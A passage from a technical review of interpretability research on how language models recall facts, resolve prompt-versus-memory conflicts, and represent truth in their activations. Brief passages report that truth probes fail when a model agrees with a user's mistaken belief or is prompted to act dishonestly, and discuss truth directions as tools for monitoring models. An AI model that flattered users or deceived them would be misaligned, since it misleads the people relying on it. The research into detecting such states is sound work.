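| LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
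| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected if the model solves the steps in order. Biran and colleagues propose that failures occur when the first step finishes so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that LLaMA 3.1 8B usually completes the necessary processing of a subject by about layer 5, since a bridge entity that first appears at layer 9 is too late for those layers to process.

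The timing only partly supports the proposal. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later when the model failed than when it succeeded, though in one of these, LLaMA 2 7B, the difference was just 0.2 layers. In the other two, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier.

A repair called back-patching provides stronger evidence. It saves an activation from a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. The model can then apply its early layers to a representation it has already partly worked out. This corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, but a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The figures therefore show what back-patching could achieve if one knew the best pair for each question in advance. Biran and colleagues don't offer it as a practical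 method, and they expect having the model write out intermediate steps to work far better. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the second lookup can start from the first layer.

### Interference from the intermediate answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used a harder word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". For 568 such queries in Llama 2 7B, they compared the correct answer, here Leopold, with two likely mistakes. The correct answer ranked highest of the three in 52.3% of cases. The intermediate answer, Maria (Mozart's mother), ranked highest in 42.4%, and the answer to the question without the first step, Constanze (Mozart's own wife), in 5.3%.

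Their explanation is that a token can't attend to later ones, so the activations at "mother" are the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In both cases, the high layers there promote "Maria". In the failures, the final token drew heavily on these high-layer activations, at around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers contained some knowledge that leads from Maria to Leopold, but they raised "Leopold" less than the incoming information raised "Maria". On this account, the second step happens late, as Biran and colleagues propose, but it fails because "Maria" has more support, not because the late layers lack the knowledge.

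Yu and colleagues propose a repair that learns where to send information back. After a normal run, a small added attention module lets a low layer read the results of higher layers:

$$B = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

$h_s$ holds the activations at the low layer, $h_t$ holds those at the higher layers, and $d'$ is the dimension of the module's queries and keys. The model adds $B$ to the input of the low layer and runs again from there. In the one example shown, after training on questions like the Mozart one, the module brought information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the final token.

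With the module at layer 6, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, and by similar amounts in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the model with the module was trained on the task and the original model was not. Part of the gain may come from learning the format of the questions and answers.

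In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, Yu and colleagues trained all the networks from scratch on the same additions of numbers below 100. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. A second pass through the same layer can evidently substitute for a second layer in arithmetic, but it is less certain that it can do so for stored facts.

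### Memory against the prompt

In two-step recall, both competing answers come from the weights, but a prompt can also supply one. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tested 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals. Neither Warsaw nor London is necessarily a mistake, since a user may want the model to ignore a falsehood or to accept a correction.

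Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in the training data. They also adopted the false capital less often when that city was common. Larger models relied more on memory, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

To find the components responsible, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick calculated how much each attention head adds to the score of the memorised answer compared with the one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, they identified a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's contribution, so the head now makes the memorised answer less likely instead of more likely.

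Strengthening memory was harder, as scaling up the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43 to 50%. The head mainly promotes place-related words. When the researchers applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, both memorised and in-context answers became rarer. There is no sign that the head selects between memory and the prompt in general.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the fact, "Apple" in this example, above the prompt's false answer in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%. Two heads in GPT-2 small accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total support for the fact. These heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple".

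Such a head needs no information about who developed the iPhone. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues had already described the same two heads as suppressing copying in general. The model can therefore give the memorized answer because a separate mechanism weakens the answer copied from the prompt.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention from the final token to "Google" by five. The fact now won in 50% of cases in GPT-2 small, and the same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B also gave 50%.

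Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. The original dataset was meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small did so for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After removing the prompts that failed this test, they still reproduced the main results in the two original models.

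But the results depended heavily on the prompts. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the score of the false answer dropped markedly, so part of the original effect came from the model continuing a sentence it had just seen. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were also about vehicles or computers, and in some categories the subject's name already contained the right answer. Changing the attention of the two GPT-2 heads did not work for subjects that were rare in the dataset.

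In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head in layer 27 strongly promoted the false answer, while support for the fact was spread over several heads. Amplifying two or three heads is therefore less likely to restore the fact in this model than in the older ones.

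## Do models represent whether a statement is true?

If a prompt contains the claim that the capital of Poland is London, a model may repeat "London" or answer "Warsaw", but neither answer shows whether the model's activations mark the claim as false. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. They disagree about how many such directions a model has and whether they represent truth or some other difference between the statements.

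### Where to read the activations

The usual truth direction $\theta$ is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. It depends on which layer and token the activations come from. Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token by activation patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt containing two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true.

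Three groups of activations moved the model towards TRUE: those at the city's name, those at the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its label. Marks and Tegmark used the group at the last word and full stop, because the model has processed the whole statement by then but has not yet reached the request for a label.

They also explain why they prefer a difference of averages to logistic regression, the standard way of training a linear probe. Suppose the truth direction overlaps with the direction for some unrelated property. Logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference, so the probe classifies well but no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of averages doesn't have this problem in their example. When they need accurate labels for new statements of the same kind, they add the tilt separately,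 using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

### The first truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They answered each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe couldn't rely on the word itself. The method, contrast-consistent search, then trains a probe to assign probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two versions by minimising

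$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from meeting that requirement by outputting 0.5 every time.

This probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%. The other models mostly ignored the misleading examples, so we can learn little about them from this test.

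However, the formula is not specific to truth. Negating a statement also reverses whether most people believe it, so a probe for popular belief would satisfy the formula just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that the method finds the most prominent difference left after the subtraction, which need not be knowledge.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers. They used labelled answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then steered the model as it wrote its answers, shifting the activations of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, each along its own truth direction. The size of each shift was a multiple of the standard deviation of the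 head's activations along that direction. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised a combined score for true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

In LLaMA-7B, the score depended on the direction used for steering. It was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' directions and 42.3% with differences of averages. Random directions barely raised the score, so the gain can't come from just disturbing the heads. However, Wang and Veitch's later experiments show that the gain isn't evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads. Li and colleagues also trained a second probe that had to be perpendicular to the first. It still did better than chance, an early sign that the information doesn't lie along a single direction.

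### Truth or plausibility?

True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a direction that seems to represent truth might only represent how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this with a dataset of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this text could recognise true translations of Spanish words, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones.

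Probes trained on factual statements transferred much better in the larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false.

Marks and Tegmark then added truth directions to the activations at the end of false translations and subtracted them at the end of true ones. The table shows how much this changed the model's labels. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or labels true statements FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones.

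| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

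The two methods produced probes of very similar accuracy on these translations, but in the 13B model their directions had very different effects.

The last row is harder to explain, because a direction from non-factual text made the model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the direction from cities did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability nearly coincide for these translations. If so, part of the other directions' effect could also come from probability. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where truth and probability have a strong negative correlation, would help to separate the two.

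### What happens with "not"

Negation was the first serious problem for truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that classifiers Azaria and Mitchell had trained on a model's activations failed on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a nearly complete failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored nearly every false negated statement above every true one.

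Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. One can write the idea as

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both cases. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ separates them in opposite ways.

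The product $\tau p$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So for these sentences, $t_P$ tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

The formula also shows what a researcher will find. The difference of averages is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two differences is

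$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements point in nearly opposite directions when $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$, are perpendicular when the lengths are equal, and align when $t_G$ is much longer. Marks and Tegmark had observed this sequence from the early to the late layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $2t_G$, which explains why adding negations to the training data helps.

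Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Two dimensions were still enough for statements joined by "and" or "or", and for statements in German. They called the structure universal, but Poulis and colleagues found that it changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers $t_G$ dominated. The model apparently represents whether the city and the country match before it incorporates the effect of "not".

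### Statements that need working out

Poulis and colleagues tested whether truth directions also work for statements that a model must check in several steps, rather than by recalling a single fact such as a city's location. They used four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Others were equations with one, two or three operations.

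They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. Probes were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. Truth became readable in much later layers, and less clearly, for equations and for counting over five or more cities.

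Probes transferred to some tasks much better than to others. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of factual statement, which is hard to explain unless arithmetic and geography share a direction. But a probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on counting over five, while one trained on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the five-city activations contained usable information that the two-city probe missed. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model solves the two-city version by checking two separate facts rather than counting.

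The weakest results may reflect the models' reasoning ability more than how they represent truth. A model has to verify $(37 + 15)/(12 - 8) = 13$ by the time it reaches the full stop, without writing out any intermediate steps. If it can't, its activations contain no correct judgement for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could judge these statements, so their results can't show whether a probe failed because the model doesn't represent truth or because it couldn't work out whether the statement was true.

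Putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement also made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Yet the question improved transfer from arithmetic to these facts. Probes trained on two-step equations averaged 0.96 with the question but transferred weakly without it.

### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that two kinds of truth may share a direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. The probe may learn a mixture of general and specific cues, and the specific ones can make it less accurate on other kinds of statement.

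Researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 when the model was agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or when the prompt told it to act as a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the data worked well in all of these cases, so a direction that covers them does exist.

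Earlier studies had treated a low cosine between two probes as evidence of separate directions. Ying and colleagues show why this can mislead. Their activations have 8,192 numbers but vary along fewer than 100 directions, and the rest of a probe's weights hardly affect its output. They therefore weight the comparison of probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

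Suppose two probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and only the first number varies in the data. Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they look nearly opposite, but their weighted cosine is 1, and they rank every statement identically. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine to compare prompts, so the near-perpendicular directions they found may exaggerate the change. However, they also found that transfer dropped sharply at some layers.

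To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements, its weakest domain. They then removed the general directions and repeated the procedure within each domain, which produced directions that were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

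The evidence for the domain-specific directions is somewhat weaker, since removing everything the domains share makes what remains unlikely to transfer. Some of what remains may also be unrelated to truth, because another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements, and its false ones may have stylistic quirks that differ by domain. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain spurious features.

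They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions, and measured how this changed the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05 and 0.93, and the steering didn't reliably change any answers.

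Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but play no causal role in its answers. Their experiment can't establish this. They extracted the general direction partly from examples of agreeing with mistaken users, and the direction specific to those examples did even more harm. Their task also required the model to recall an answer, whereas Marks and Tegmark asked it to judge a finished statement, and a direction could strongly influence judgement without affecting recall.

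### Neither true nor false

A probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

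They let the two-label probes abstain when uncertain, but the probes still often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. Their method trains a separate classifier for each of three labels: true, false and neither. It uses every token in the statement, because the last one may not carry the signal, and learns which tokens matter. It classified the statements and transferred to new topics better than the older probes did.

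Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode "neither true nor false" as a distinct signal. A simpler explanation is possible because the statements in this class use invented names such as Staakess. Features like the "unknown" ones that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 would be enough to pick out such names. The signal may therefore reflect whether the model recognizes the name more than how it assesses the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples of missing knowledge.

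They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth on a single axis. But their design would produce this result even if models did. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unfamiliar ones at (0, 1), so that the first axis alone separates true from false. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class gives the direction (1.5, −0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −0.5) for "false". The cosine between these directions is −0.8, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1.

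### When the context changes

Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies the statement. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far the truth direction itself moves when a document is added to the prompt. It should not move if it reflects only what the model learned in training. They tested four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on political and scientific claims, film plots, legal texts and other material.

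For each statement, they instructed the model once to support it and once to refute it, and subtracted the activations for the wrong choice from those for the right one. They did this with and without a relevant text in the prompt and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors, $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}$$

The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones, with the smallest angle near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Texts that contradicted the model's stored knowledge produced larger angles than texts that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, a contradicting text turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of irrelevant text did.

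These angles probably don't measure truth. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" for a statement would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the angle doesn't depend on which choice is correct. It may show how context changes the model's representation of supporting or refuting a claim. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along the vectors flips the model's output, which would also fit this reading.

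### Is it a belief?

A state can separate true from false statements without being a belief. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

Truth directions are accurate for simple facts. They are partly coherent, since they handle "not" and "and" from the middle layers on. Coherence also involves degrees of confidence, which ordinary probes don't measure reliably. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read its state. Truth directions are weakest on uniformity, because they change with the layer, the prompt and the kind of statement. The evidence that models use them is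 strong when the model has to label a short statement and weak when it has to recall an answer.

A family of overlapping truth directions therefore fits the evidence better than a single universal one. This family would include a fairly general direction for statements the model can check against stored facts. The successful transfers between numbers, translations and cities are hard to explain if every subject has its own separate direction.

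This general direction tracks more than how probable the text is, at least in models of about 8 billion parameters or more. It may still track something other than truth, such as what the training text mostly asserts. Ravfogel and colleagues show in a small artificial model that a truth direction can arise simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A direction learned from city locations would be better evidence that the model represents truth if it also ranked unpopular facts above popular myths.

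## How is the truth signal computed, and why does training produce it?

A language model could learn to predict the next token without marking statements as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues explain why it might learn to mark them anyway, and how it could compute whether a statement is true. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that marks the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

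### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a set of news articles in which annotators labelled each mention of an event by whether the event happened. Of the mentions whose label was certain, 2.1% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. So if one mention in an article is false, the probability that another is false rises from roughly 2% to 4%.

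The effect is small, and the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article's statements are true. An accurate report that a bridge did not collapse therefore contains a "false" mention, so the count may show that denials cluster rather than false statements.

To calculate the possible gain, the researchers invented a simple kind of text. Each example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "Eiffel Tower, Paris, Colosseum, Rome". With probability $\rho$, both attributes, $y$ and $y'$, are right. Otherwise, both are random choices from a set of $A$ attributes.

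Suppose a model has memorised every fact but ignores whether the first pair was true. The best it can do for $y'$ is to give the right attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly. A model that tracks truth can be certain after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. For large $A$, their average prediction losses are

$$L_{\text{ignore}} \approx -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{A} \qquad L_{\text{track}} = (1-\rho)\log A$$

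Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$-\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This gain is the binary entropy of $\rho$. It is largest when half the examples are true, at one bit per prediction, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true. These figures assume that the truth of the first pair fully determines the truth of the second. In the news articles the connection is far weaker, so a single earlier statement would help much less, although a long text contains many such statements.

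### Adding the expected attribute and subtracting the stated one

Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a very small transformer on this text. It had one layer and one attention head, which always spread its attention evenly, and every token had its own dimension, so they could read the learned matrix $W$ directly. It had roughly this structure:

$$We_x = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \alpha_1 e_x \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

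Here $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the input vectors for a subject and an attribute, and $u_y$ is the vector that promotes $y$ as the next token. The right attribute for $x$ is $g(x)$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. The coefficients are all positive. A position that attends to both tokens receives the sum:

$$\zeta(x,y) = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x$$

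The model computes $\zeta$ by adding the vector for the expected attribute and subtracting the vector for the stated one, then doing the same for the subject. Suppose all the coefficients are 1. For "Eiffel Tower, Paris", the expected and stated attributes are the same, as are the subjects, so everything cancels and the squared length of $\zeta$ is 0. For "Eiffel Tower, Rome", the model adds Paris, subtracts Rome, adds the Colosseum and subtracts the Eiffel Tower. These are four perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the squared length is 4. For other coefficients, the gap in squared length between false and true pairs is $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

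A linear probe can't yet use this gap to separate true pairs from false ones. Suppose we have two true pairs, "Eiffel Tower, Paris" and "Colosseum, Rome", and make two false pairs by swapping the cities. Since $\zeta$ is the sum of a subject part and an attribute part, the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false vectors. Any linear score therefore has the same total for both groups, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

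Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length, solves this problem. At the attribute's position, the stream also contains the token's own vector and a position vector, each of length 1. Attention adds half of $\zeta$, because it averages over two tokens. If the other positional terms cancel, the squared length is 2 for a true pair and $2 + 4/4 = 3$ for a false one. After normalisation, the component along the position vector is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for every true pair and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ for every false one. A probe on this component alone can therefore separate true pairs from false ones perfectly, whatever the subject.

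The rescaling also makes the signal useful for prediction. A true pair leaves little in the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges what remains, including the support for the next subject's attribute, and the model becomes more confident. This support is smaller after a false pair, and in the idealised solution the second subject's correct attribute is then only as likely as the first subject's.

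The construction assumes that each attribute belongs to exactly one subject, but many landmarks share the attribute Paris. The model could not subtract the Eiffel Tower from a single expected subject, but it could still compare the attributes, which would preserve part of the gap.

### Memorising first, separating later

In a fuller version, the researchers trained all the weights, including the token vectors and the attention, on 512 subjects with 99% true examples. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it gave the right attribute a probability close to 1, even after a false pair. A probe began to separate true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the model's predictions after false pairs became less confident. As the derivation predicts, the probe worked only on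 activations taken after normalisation.

Making falsehoods rarer delayed this second phase, but it still occurred when one example in 1,000 was false. With no false examples at all, the model still learned to separate true from false if its attention was fixed, but no truth signal appeared if it could learn its own attention. The researchers' analysis suggests that a first pair that is always true carries no useful information about the second, so the model learns to ignore it.

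The same order appeared when the researchers trained small transformers with MLP layers on sentences from CounterFact. However, each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, and they left transfer between relations for later work. Transfer is a large part of what needs explaining, because in larger models, probes trained on number comparisons can also classify translations as true or false. The single component in the derivation could in principle serve every relation, but this is untested.

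To see whether a real model goes through the same phases, Ravfogel and colleagues examined training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. They had each snapshot complete a final statement after a context that was either all true or all false. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the answer after a false context than after a true one, measured as a difference in entropy.

| Training step | Right answer ranked first | AUROC of probe for the context's truth | Added uncertainty after false context |
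|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap here. The probe improves while the model is still memorising, and neither change is abrupt. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing during a real model's training.

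A more serious difference is that they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They present normalisation as one possible mechanism, and it doesn't seem to be the main one in Pythia, the only large model where they looked for it. The broader idea that a model compares the attribute it predicted with the one in the text doesn't depend on normalisation and remains plausible.

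If models track truth because false statements cluster together in training text, they should be less likely to give right answers after false statements. In Llama-3-8B, the right answer to a question about someone's language was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the right answer's probability, even after false sentences. But the model may have been continuing a pattern in the false prompts, where every sentence named the wrong language, and it could have learned to do that without clusters of falsehoods in its training text.

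*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies the question through models' outputs instead of their activations, and treats prediction as a form of compression. It takes models' repetition of common human falsehoods as a sign that the training objective doesn't inherently favor true statements. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model doesn't inherently favor them either, since $g(x)$ is the attribute that most often follows the subject, whether or not it is true.

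### True heads and False heads

Attention heads could also make this kind of comparison. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that Vicuna-33B, a LLaMA-based chat model, uses to judge statements about a short text. In one prompt, Tom has a car, Lisa a piano and John a sweater, and the model has to judge whether the person who has the car is Lisa. Other versions also require stored knowledge, for example that a selfless person is altruistic.

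Attribution patching traced the model's "Yes" or "No" back to an MLP layer in the middle of the network, and then to four heads in layers 14 and 15. Two of them, the True heads, activate when the pairing in the statement matches the one in the text, and the other two, the False heads, activate when it doesn't. In the example, earlier heads bring information about the piano to "Lisa" and information about Tom to "car", and this mismatch activates the False heads.

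To test the heads, Ni and colleagues made the True heads attend in the expected way and switched off the False heads whenever the right answer was "Yes", and did the reverse when it was "No". This raised average accuracy on three tasks by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in the 13B model and 6% in the 33B model. Because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide which heads to activate, the test shows that later components use these heads, but not how reliable the heads are by themselves. However, on 96 examples in Vicuna-33B, the heads' normal activity separated true statements from false ones well.

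Ni and colleagues also trained small classifiers on four numbers, the strongest attention weight of each head. The classifiers were 87.1% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and 85.6% accurate on factual statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Vicuna-33B itself scored 96.8% and 89.7%. "True" means different things in the two tasks, since in the first it means only agreement with a given sentence. The heads may detect whether a statement matches whatever the model compares it with, which could be either the prompt or a stored fact.

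Ni and colleagues' interventions on the heads are useful because many heads carry a readable signal that has little effect on the output. *COMPASS* (2026) found many heads that distinguish a model's correct attempts at a problem from its incorrect ones, but the causal effect was concentrated in very few of them.

Even the results of an intervention can be biased towards the heads that researchers expect to matter. Wang and Veitch point out that researchers often use the same activations to choose heads and to calculate steering directions. If a probe works poorly on a head, the steering direction for that head is probably noisy too, and steering will then have little effect there even if the model relies on the head. Ni and colleagues avoided this particular problem by changing the heads' attention instead of steering along a direction.

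### Do truth neurons encode truth?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that support true answers in general. They used TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false option, labelled A and B in random order. Using integrated gradients, they scored each neuron's contribution to the right letter and to the wrong one, and kept neurons for which the difference was large on many questions and reliably above zero. They then set these neurons to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions, also with two options) and MMLU (exam questions with four options).

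| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6% | 63.5 → 62.9% | 62.1 → 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9% | 58.6 → 55.2% | 51.9 → 44.5% |
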